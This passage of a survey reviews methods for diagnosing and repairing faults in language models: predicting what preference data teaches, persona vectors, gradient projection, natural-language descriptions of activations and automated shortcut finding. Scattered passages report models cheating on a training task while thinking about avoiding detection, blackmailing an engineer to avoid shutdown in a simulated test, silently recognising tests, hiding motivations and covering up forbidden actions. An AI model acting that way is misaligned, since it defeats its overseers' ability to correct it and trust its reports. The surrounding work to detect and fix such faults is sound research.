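
or about 90% of cases. But reviewers who see the same misleading explanation may all make the same mistake, and a majority vote then adds much less. Having them judge the case separately, before they see the model's reasons or each other's answers, would at least reduce the anchoring.

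## Do explanations help developers correct large language models?

The reviewers in those experiments judged one email, one picture or one worked solution at a time. A large language model writes free text on any subject, so reviewers have no short list of classes for which to mark evidence as relevant or irrelevant. Its faults are often tendencies spread over many answers, such as flattering users or helping with harmful requests, and crossing out a word in one prompt does little to correct them.

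With large language models, the people who give feedback also change. Explaining such a model from the inside requires access to its parameters or training data, so the work usually falls to the developer or to researchers with the same access. They study explanations of the model's internal activity or of the data, and they often repair the model by changing how it is trained.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

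Once a language model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it to behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A common method, direct preference optimisation, makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

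A label records which answer is better but not why. If the better answers also happen to contain more emojis, the model may learn to use emojis. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the ideal result of such training with a standard formula:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x before training, and π* is the probability afterwards. r is the reward implied by the labels, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model uses emojis in 10% of its answers, the labels amount to a reward of 1 for emojis, β is 0.5, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Training multiplies the odds of an emoji by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share to 45%.

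The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to find such unintended lessons before training. They studied Dolci, a preference dataset that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published with its Olmo models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 took some of the preferences from a heuristic and others from a GPT model acting as judge. Ai2 had already caught one unintended lesson, that wordiness is better, which such pipelines often teach, and had adjusted the data to favour shorter answers.

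Goodfire's method has five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder records which learned features are active in each chosen and rejected answer.
2. A program clusters features that tend to be active together, such as features for refusing a request.
3. It groups pairs of answers that involve similar features, ignoring which answer was chosen. Otherwise the grouping itself could create the differences that the next step looks for.
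4. For each feature cluster and each group of pairs, it calculates whether the labels favour those features more than they do in the rest of the data.
5. A language model, GPT-5-mini, describes the clusters in words, and a person inspects the strongest results along with example answers.

In the fourth step, the program scores each pair of answers on a cluster of features. Each feature counts as +1 if only the chosen answer activates it, −1 if only the rejected answer does, and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over the cluster. Suppose a cluster has four refusal features, and in one pair two of them are active only in the rejected answer while the other two don't differ. The score is −2/4 = −0.5. If the pairs about crime fiction average −0.5 and all other pairs average −0.1, the difference is −0.4, which predicts that training will make the model refuse less in response to crime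 fiction.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Ai2's example answers, made their predictions, and then ran the preference training, comparing the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after that training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method groups similar prompts and identifies what the labels favour in each group. Its R² was 0.58, partly because many of the groups each made up only about 0.1% of the data, which is often too little to change the model noticeably.

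The high figure calls for some caution because the researchers used the same autoencoder to make the predictions and measure the outcome, and took the test prompts from the training dataset. The result shows that the model moved in the direction of its labels on familiar prompts. It is weaker evidence about learned behaviour that appears on unrelated subjects, or about behaviour for which the autoencoder has no feature.

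The version that starts from prompts did find faults that an ordinary test would probably miss. After preference training, the model gave more flattering answers to speculative physics questions, though its overall flattery hardly changed. It also got better at naming the benchmark a test question came from, which makes its scores on such benchmarks less trustworthy. When asked for help on sensitive subjects, it added more links, nearly all of them invented. *where do llm values come from*, which also studies how training changes Olmo, contrasts this approach with an earlier one that predicts unintended behaviour only if the researcher already knows what kind to test for.

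### Tracing a fault to its training examples

Developers can also use a prediction about a group of answer pairs to decide which examples to read. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Developers routinely test for this fault. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the chosen answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected answer discouraged it. Another group of pairs concerned fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training made Olmo more likely to write such stories, a fault that nobody would have written a test for.

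This tracing was possible because Ai2 publishes its data, training recipes and versions of the model from different stages. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, says the team could change one part of the process and compare the result with Ai2's official models. Outsiders can't do this with a model whose developer keeps the data private.

Correcting the suspect examples can reduce a model's harmful behaviour. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* tested this on OLMo 2 7B, an older Ai2 model that had also learned to comply with harmful requests it previously refused. The researchers used a probe of the model's internal activity to flag the responsible training pairs. Removing those pairs and retraining the model reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without harming general performance. Swapping the pairs' chosen and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that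 many of the labels were the wrong way round. Once trained, the probe cost a tenth as much as having a language model judge the examples or using gradient-based methods, and it outperformed both.

Refusal may be an unusually easy case. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a broader test on the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers scored 25,000 examples for how much each was likely to contribute to a behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random. They tried probes, a language model that read every example, and variants of Goodfire's methods. Many behaviours came back even when the model trained only on a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. Refusal was the main exception. Their best guess is that no small set of examples teaches the behaviours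 that came back, and that training on almost any assistant-like answers may bring them out. If they are right, a developer can find the highest-scoring examples objectionable, delete them and still have the same fault.

### Changing what training can teach

Developers can also keep the data and intervene while the model trains on it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, do this with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a character trait. The developer only has to describe the trait in words:

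1. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user and to be candid, and writes questions likely to bring out the trait.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model checks which answers show the trait.
3. The researchers average the internal activity over the answers with the trait and over those without it. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector.

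They tested vectors for malice, flattery and inventing facts on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned the models on various datasets, the shift in a model's activity along a vector correlated strongly with the change in the trait, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97. The vectors can also be used to screen training data. An example is suspect if its answer lies much further along the vector than the model's own answer to the same prompt. This comparison takes extra computation, because the model has to answer the training prompts first.

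Subtracting the vector whenever the finished model runs reduced the traits but also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards. This can work because the vector supplies the trait, so the parameters don't have to change to produce it. Suppose the training answers have a flattery level of 5 and the model's own answers a level of 2. Ordinary training changes the parameters to raise the model's level by 3. If the developer adds 3 along the vector during training, the parameters don't need to raise the level, and the model should still be close to 2 once the vector is removed. If the developer adds only 1, the parameters still have to raise it by 2.

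Persona vectors require someone to name the trait. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, have people look for the unwanted concept instead. They search the model's activity for directions that matter in fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder or a statistical method that finds the main directions of variation. As in SHIFT, people then pick out the directions that have nothing to do with the intended task. During a new round of fine-tuning, the program removes these directions from the activity at every step:

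h′ = h − Σᵢ vᵢ (vᵢᵀ h)

h is the activity at one point in the model, and each vᵢ is an unwanted direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. P-ClArC used a similar formula to stop a finished model from using a cue. Here the aim is to stop the model from learning to use it, so the removal ends when training does.

Casademunt and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning, such as on insecure code. Their method reduced harmful answers on other subjects by a factor of ten, and the model still learned its training task. The method requires extra search and human reading, and the result depends on people recognising the right directions.

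Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, raise two objections to this kind of ablation. Someone has to identify the unwanted concept, and nobody expected emergent misalignment before researchers came across it. Removing a direction completely can also take away something that the model needs for the task. Their own method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in the resulting changes to each table of weights. It then discards that model and trains again from the start, subtracting this pattern from every update:

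g′ = g − ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ u vᵀ

g is the change that training would make to a table of weights, u vᵀ is the pattern, and the angle brackets measure how much of the pattern g contains. If an update contains 0.4 of the pattern, GRASP subtracts 0.4 of it and keeps the rest. Whatever the model already had along that direction stays as it was.

In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by insecure code and kept 98% of what the model had gained on the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. The method relies on the unwanted factor being the same in every example while the task varies. If the task is very uniform, the strongest pattern could be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the pattern and decide whether to remove it, so human judgement is still useful, but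 it comes later and covers less material.

### Four repairs on the same preference data

Most earlier tests of such methods used small datasets built to teach one fault. Bhalla and colleagues compared four kinds of repair on Dolci, which teaches many things at once. All four give training some other way to account for the unwanted trait, so that the model has less reason to adopt it:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual words and symbols, that show the trait.
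- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, such as "use plenty of emojis". The model can then learn to use emojis when asked, and the developer leaves the request out after training.
- Activation steering adds a direction during training, as with persona vectors.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, giving r′ = r − λs, where s measures the trait and λ sets the strength of the correction.

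In the emoji example, subtracting 1 cancels the accidental reward, and emojis stay at 10%. Subtracting 2 turns the reward into a penalty of 1 and reduces emojis to about 1.5%. Reward shaping can therefore push a model further than the data would, whereas filtering can only stop it from learning more.

The researchers first planted faults by rewriting 5% of the training data. One version of the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a standard set of tests. Others became too cheerful, too formal, overconfident or reluctant to disagree. The repairs substantially reduced the planted traits in most cases. Removing single words worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence, which no particular word expresses.

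The faults that came with Dolci were harder to correct. Preference training had increased the use of bold type, tables, emojis, horizontal lines and em dashes, which a program can count exactly. Removing individual symbols and reward shaping worked best, bringing these habits close to their earlier levels with little loss of general ability. But correcting one habit usually changed the others too. For example, a probe trained to detect bold type responded to decorated text in general. Using features from a sparse autoencoder changed the other habits less, but it also reduced the targeted habit less, perhaps because the autoencoder had split "bold" into several features and the repair used only some of them.

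The researchers tested harmful requests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before preference training, the models had refused more harmful requests than afterward, but also more harmless ones, so a good repair had to restore only the refusals of harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that did this fairly consistently. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

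The researchers first tried to strengthen refusals by using activation steering while the model trained on the chosen answers, but afterwards the refusal vector had less effect on the model than before. Many of the chosen answers comply with harmful requests, so training on them conflicted with the steering, and the model apparently learned to bypass the vector. Steering towards refusal on the *rejected* answers worked better. The vector then accounted for the refusals in those answers, so training put less pressure on the model to suppress them.

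The repairs were least successful on the rare faults that the prompt-based method had found. On average, they reduced the flattery about physics, the odd fan fiction, the recognition of benchmarks and the invented links, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers filtered out the fan fiction examples, yet preference training still made such stories somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Strengthening the correction for flattery in general only returned it to its level before preference training, which was already high, and eventually lowered the model's general performance.

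Bhalla and colleagues attribute most of these failures to their mathematical assumption that the reward is a sum of independent concepts. Flattery about physics combines two concepts, and a repair aimed at it has to avoid changing the reward for either one elsewhere. The method was therefore better at finding narrow faults than at repairing them.

### Descriptions of internal activity in words

When a fault appears in a finished model, the developer may have no idea which data to examine. The features of a sparse autoencoder can provide clues, but someone has to work out what each feature means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first receives the activity at one point in the text, h, and writes a description, t. The second receives only the description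 and tries to reconstruct the activity, giving ĥ:

h → t → ĥ

Training rewards both copies for making ĥ as close to h as possible. If the text is about a recipe with chocolate, a description that mentions chocolate should allow a better reconstruction than one that mentions only food. Training does not change the original model.

An accurate reconstruction is only indirect evidence that a description is faithful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training directly rewards understandable or faithful descriptions. They report that the descriptions still became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested, for example by mentioning a user's occupation when the conversation implied it.

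Anthropic used the tool to investigate several faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. This diagnosis points most clearly to a repair, because developers can correct training data. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions referred to ways of avoiding detection. That helps explain the incident but doesn't identify what the developer should change.

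The descriptions can also show that a test of a repair is unreliable, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may look repaired when it isn't. In one simulated scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs it did not, and its written reasoning raised no suspicion of a test, but one description of its activity read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions suggested awareness of a test 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems in a well-known coding benchmark and below 1% for real conversations, which makes it less likely that the tool produces such descriptions everywhere.

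To measure how much the tool helps, Anthropic tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have one hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated investigator had to name the motivation. Without access to the training data that caused the fault, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool's descriptions and in less than 3% with other tools. The improvement is large in relative terms, but the investigator still usually failed. In earlier versions of this test, successful investigators used internal tools to trace the habits back to the training data, which also worked for the language-switching fault.

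The descriptions can be wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check an invented claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods. The tool is also limited by how much computation it needs. Training it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and it writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every point it describes, which makes it impractical to cover a long conversation in full.

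### When reading the activity does not correct the answer

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers who find the right information inside a model can use it to correct the model's answers directly, without retraining. The model had to recognise which of 400 medical messages described cases needing urgent attention. Doctors had judged that 144 described hazards, such as overdoses and dangerous drug combinations, and that the other 256 were harmless.

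Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, recognised only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), yet a probe that read its internal activity separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points, but that figure compares the share of hazards recognised with an AUC, which is a different measure. The gap is still large in a fairer comparison, with both at the same false-alarm rate. The model raised a false alarm on about 16% of the harmless cases, and at that rate a probe with this AUC must catch at least 88% of the hazards.

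It is less clear that the probe was detecting medical knowledge. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 of these were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of these were hazards. A classifier that recognised only where a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe did much better, but some of its success could still come from recognising the source of each case.

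The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways. In Steerling-8B, a concept-bottleneck language model that had recognised 51 hazards, they changed the values of named medical concepts. In Qwen, they raised the sparse autoencoder features most closely linked to hazards. They also shifted Qwen's activations along the average difference between recognised and missed hazards, once in the layer where words for an emergency differed most in rank between the two groups and once in the layer where the probe had worked best. The results for Steerling-8B cover only the cases written by the doctor.

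| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift in the layer chosen by word ranks, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift in the layer chosen by the probe, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
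| Qwen: shift in the layer chosen by the probe, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last intervention was clearly useful. It raised the number of recognised hazards from 65 to 80 (56% of the total), but left three quarters of the original errors in place. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on. At strength 1, a random direction corrected seven errors, while the chosen one corrected five. For Steerling-8B, the best setting for the hazard concepts was off, and its effect was statistically indistinguishable from switching off random concepts. This suggests the edits disturbed the model without giving it the intended information.

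The failure of the autoencoder features is weaker evidence than it looks. Editing them produced no corrections and no losses, so the edit seems not to have affected the decisions. The researchers trained this autoencoder on about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases, a tiny amount of text, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, far more than in a good sparse autoencoder. The experiment therefore does not contradict SHIFT, which removed features that a classifier was already using, whereas Basu and colleagues needed the model to start using information that was present but had not led to the right answer.

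A probe can detect information that the rest of the model doesn't use, but an intervention can correct an answer only if it reaches the part of the computation that produces that answer. This difference showed in the experiment, where the direction that separated recognised from missed hazards had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separated hazards from harmless cases (1 would mean the same direction). Both models were small by 2026 standards. The study tested changes made while a model runs, so its results don't apply to the repairs through training described above.

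### What developers now expect from explanations

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible. They define an explanation as actionable if it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose other than studying models. They want researchers to carry out the proposed action themselves, on realistic models and data, and check that it doesn't damage the model's other abilities.

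Orgad and colleagues also ask for comparisons with simpler methods. This is a demanding standard for language models, because a developer can often change a model's behaviour by rewording its instructions or fine-tuning it on better examples. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which these two approaches often worked better than steering the model's internal activity. An intervention that corrects a quarter of the errors is of little use if a clearer instruction would correct half. But a developer can't write an instruction against an unexpected fault in the data until someone has found it.

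By these standards, Goodfire's work on refusals is among the stronger examples, because the researchers tested the repair and checked the model's general performance. Their work on flattery about physics only partly meets the standards, because the diagnosis was concrete but the repair had no reliable effect.

Research teams at large developers have made a similar shift. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that the team would instead concentrate on work that could improve safety within about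 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why. Reading what a model writes may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for monitors in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

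## Is human feedback on explanations worth its cost, and can AI supply it?

Developers who pay people to correct explanations could spend the same money on more labelled examples. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that correcting explanations requires computing them, giving people time to understand and answer them, and then processing the answers and retraining the model. Only some of the 15 studies in their survey discussed efficiency, and those counted the explanations computed or the time people spent, but not the computation used for retraining. That computation matters most for large models and for methods that retrain after every round of feedback.

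### An hour of explanations or an hour of labels

People work more slowly when they have to give reasons. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) cites a 2007 experiment in which labelling a document and marking its relevant passages took twice as long as labelling alone. For the same money, a developer could have twice as many documents labelled without reasons.

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared labels and rationales for sentences from film reviews. Crowdworkers took an average of 141 seconds to label a sentence and 110 seconds to highlight the words that supported a label they already had. The researchers used these times to estimate how much they could add to a set of 1,000 labelled sentences in a given amount of annotation time. Half an hour, for example, would yield 13 new labelled sentences or rationales for 16 of the original ones.

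Half an hour spent on rationales improved a language model's performance on reviews from other sources about as much as 24 hours of labelling, but 48 hours of labelling improved it more. The table shows a stricter test, the share of film reviews that the model judged correctly both in their original form and after someone had edited them to change their meaning. The model scored 71.8% without extra annotation.

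| Extra time | Labels | Rationales | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| 5 hours | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

People can produce only five rationales in ten minutes, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 12 points, so the smaller differences mean little. The rationales also had less room to improve the model, because people could add them only to the original 1,000 sentences. Adding them to all 1,000 would take about 31 hours.

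Other experiments in *ER-Test* suggest ways to get rationales with less human effort. With the full training set, rationales for 5% of the sentences, selected using the model's attributions, raised accuracy on one set of unfamiliar film reviews from 89.8% to 96.5%. Rationales for every sentence gave 95.5%. A ready-made list of positive and negative words, which a program applied to all the sentences, gave 95.8%. Neither shortcut was reliable on artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as handling negation. On reviews from the original source, accuracy was about 94% with or without rationales, so an ordinary test would have shown no benefit.

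Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, ran a comparison closer to debugging, because their annotators saw the model's attributions and described what was wrong with them. In one example, the model rated the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive and gave "distressing" little weight. The annotator described the pattern (a negative word, "than", a positive word) and advised giving the negative word more weight. A program turned this into a rule and looked for similar sentences in unlabelled data, such as one calling something "more depressing than entertaining". It then trained the model on those sentences, using the annotator's label and advice.

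For hate speech, labelling a message took 12 seconds, inspecting the attributions took 5, and writing an explanation took 25. In one task, annotators found a fault worth explaining in only 16% of the messages, so 80 minutes produced 34 explanations. Annotators could have produced 394 labels in the same time, or about 12 for every explanation. The table compares the results for BERT-Large when it was trained on one source and tested on another.

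| Task and annotation time | F1 before | Best method using labels | Explanations | All available labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, first source (80 minutes) | 31.4 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| Hate speech, second source (94 minutes) | 41.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Music reviews to film reviews (15 minutes) | 87.7 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 94.4 |

Explanations outperformed the best use of labels in all three tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant in the first. The experiment compared results after a fixed amount of time, so it doesn't show how many more hours of labelling would have closed the gap. The time given for explanations is probably too low, because the individual steps in the first task add up to about 74 of the 80 minutes, which leaves little time for the two other annotators who checked each explanation.

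Much of the gain came from the extra labels the rules produced. In the first task, rules from the 34 explanations labelled 329 more messages, about 75% of them correctly. Without these labels, the advice about attributions raised F1 only to 37.5, less than ordinary labelling did. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018) also turns explanations into rules that label many examples. It reports that ordinary labels work better once there are enough of them, because they are more accurate than those from the rules.

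The advice about attributions was more useful against bias. For each of various groups, Yao and colleagues measured how far the false alarm rate for messages mentioning that group was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. In the first task, the total for BERT-Large fell from 124 to 56 with the advice alone, whereas ordinary further training on labels raised it to 175. Training with the advice took about 50 seconds per iteration instead of 30.

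The time needed to label a sentence differs greatly between the two studies. Yao and colleagues' annotators, who were computer science graduate students, took 4 seconds to label a sentence from the film review collection that *ER-Test* also used, and 14 seconds to write an explanation. At those speeds, the labels that took 24 hours in *ER-Test* would take 41 minutes, and the rationales that took half an hour would take about 4 minutes. Collecting rationales would still be faster, but by a factor of ten instead of almost fifty.

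### When an explanation tells the model nothing new

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) gave a language model explanations of why earlier examples had their labels, using a search to find those relevant to each new example. This raised accuracy from below 65% to above 95% on an artificial task, but brought no improvement on three existing datasets of sentences with human-written explanations.

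Hase and Bansal suggest that a large model may already know what an explanation says, or be able to work it out from the input. An explanation can help by supplying information the model lacks. In one example, a question asks how long it takes to get from Addis Ababa to Dessie, and the answer depends on knowing that the person asking wants the time by car. The search also has to find an explanation that applies to the new case, and the model has to be able to use it. Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of six such conditions failed on the existing collections.

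These explanations taught a model a task rather than correcting its reasons, and the model, RoBERTa, is small by current standards. But the argument also applies to debugging. "This word is positive" gives a language model little new information, whereas "the hospital's tag is not a symptom" may contradict its training data.

### Retraining only the last layer

One of the least demanding repairs uses no explanations. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed retraining only the last layer of a trained network, using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. The network may already have learned the right cue as well as the shortcut, in which case retraining only has to change how much weight the last layer gives each one.

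Suppose a classifier of online comments treats any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. The developer sorts the comments into four groups:

| | Mentions a religion | Doesn't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 400 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 150 | 6,000 |

The developer then draws 150 comments from each group. In this sample of 600, half of the comments that mention a religion are abusive, as are half of those that don't, so mentioning a religion no longer helps predict abuse. Fitting one layer to 600 examples takes very little computation.

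But the developer has to know the shortcut, be able to tell which examples contain it, and have examples in all four groups. The smallest group limits how much data the method can use.

The paper on *UNMASK* compares last-layer retraining with other repairs on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. It judges each repair by the model's accuracy in the worst-scoring of 16 groups. Each group contains either toxic or harmless comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female.

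| Repair | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Main model trained alongside a small model that sees only the shortcuts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Directions for the shortcuts erased | 65.4% | 64.6% |

The ranking changed for models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining BERT's last layer lowered its ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and didn't make it more robust. According to the paper, this is because adjusting the last layer can't correct grammatical patterns that are spread across three classes. A version of the method that uses a small shortcut-only model raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test for misleading word patterns, by 12.6 points.

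### Faults that call for an explanation

Feedback on explanations should have an advantage when the developer doesn't know about the shortcut, because balancing the data requires knowing which cue to balance. But the explanation must reveal that cue, and the tests with planted faults showed that explanations often don't.

Human feedback on explanations should also be the better choice when all the available data share the fault. In the biographies used to test SHIFT, two of the four groups were empty. Switching off gender features and retraining still worked about as well as training on balanced data, which a developer in this position would not have. For the pneumonia model, balancing the data would not be enough even if every group had plenty of patients. Balancing could stop asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma could say that asthma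 should raise it.

The missing cases may also exist but take a long time to find. If one message in 1,000 belongs to the rarest group and a developer needs 50 of them, annotators have to look through about 50,000 messages. At 12 seconds each, this takes 167 hours. If a person can recognise the faulty cue in a few explanations, marking it will almost certainly take less time. When the developer already knows the shortcut and can easily collect balanced examples, last-layer retraining is the obvious method to try first.

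### A program that finds and tests shortcuts

*UNMASK* replaces the person who looks for shortcuts with two language models and a series of tests:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes suspicious patterns. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that detects it.
2. Qwen3-32B checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that doesn't.
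3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
4. The program checks whether the classifier still tends to predict that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and Qwen3-32B checks the edits. If the probability of the label drops by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the program concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

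The same lines of code then sort the training examples into groups for last-layer retraining, so nobody has to label the groups by hand. The comparison above used groups made this way. The 71.8% for BERT is slightly better than the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-labelled groups.

For pairs of sentences, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after the statistical test. They included heavy word overlap as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, and negation as a sign of contradiction. The final test confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six. The pattern most strongly associated with a label in the data was "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. The test didn't confirm that either model used it, but with only 27 edited pairs, it could easily have missed a real effect. A reviewer who checked 100 edits from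 two tasks found that 94 preserved the right answer and 98 removed the pattern.

A full run cost about $10 in language model fees. Yao and colleagues' annotators did 80 minutes of work, which cost about $27 at $20 an hour, but their task was different.

The figure of nine out of ten does not measure the share of all shortcuts that the program can find, because researchers already knew the main shortcuts in this dataset and GPT-4o's training data may have described them. The program can also find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, which excludes most faults of topic, style or meaning. In the online comments, its patterns covered six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female".

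### Judgements that remain with people

For the online comments, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". *UNMASK* lists this pattern as a shortcut, but insults are close to what people mean by a toxic comment. The tests show that the classifier uses these words, but someone still has to decide whether it should. GPT-4o decided this when it proposed the pattern, based on a task definition written by people.

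A repair can also help some people and harm others. The paper compares *UNMASK*'s patterns with a simple list of words typical of toxic comments, both combined with the method that uses a small shortcut-only model. For all eight identities, the classifier repaired with *UNMASK*'s patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the classifier repaired with the word list. It therefore raised fewer false alarms about people who mention their religion or race but missed more of the abuse aimed at them, and testing the classifier cannot settle which kind of error matters more. Its accuracy in the worst group was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the word list.

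AI agents can also do some of the reading of learned features that people did for SHIFT. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two agents. One searches for features that are more active in one group of prompts than in another, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text. The other proposes a description of a feature, writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not, and revises the description based on the results. The initial description of one feature in Google's Gemma 2 models was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that the feature responded to informal French. A person who relied on the first description could easily have switched off the wrong feature.

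The researchers ranked the descriptions using seven automatic measures. A revised description came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures don't measure how often the descriptions were right, and the comparison favours revision because up to four revised descriptions competed with one original. If the ranking were random, a revised one could come first 80% of the time. The case of the French feature is better evidence that testing can correct a description.

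The agent can search far more features than a person could, but here too someone first has to suspect a problem and tell it what subject to look for. In a safety test, for example, the user asked for a feature related to dangerous content and mentioned explosives.

### Use outside research

In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen explanation-based debugging widely used in applications, probably because it is difficult to set up outside a research environment. There were exceptions, such as the paper recommender with thumbs beside its terms, which ran on a public website. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested adding feedback to the visualisation tools that developers already use, and testing it with the people who would eventually give it.

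Since then, some of the clearest documented uses have come from companies that build language models. Anthropic, for example, traced Claude's language-switching fault to its training data. Anthropic's own specialists read the explanations, and they could also inspect the data.

Researchers are also building tools for developers of smaller models. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a program that starts from a suspicious prediction, finds the training examples that influenced it most, and traces them back through the steps that prepared the data. The fault may be in the preparation code, for example in a step that filled in missing values badly. Correcting that step repairs every example it affected, which would take less work than having people mark those examples one at a time.
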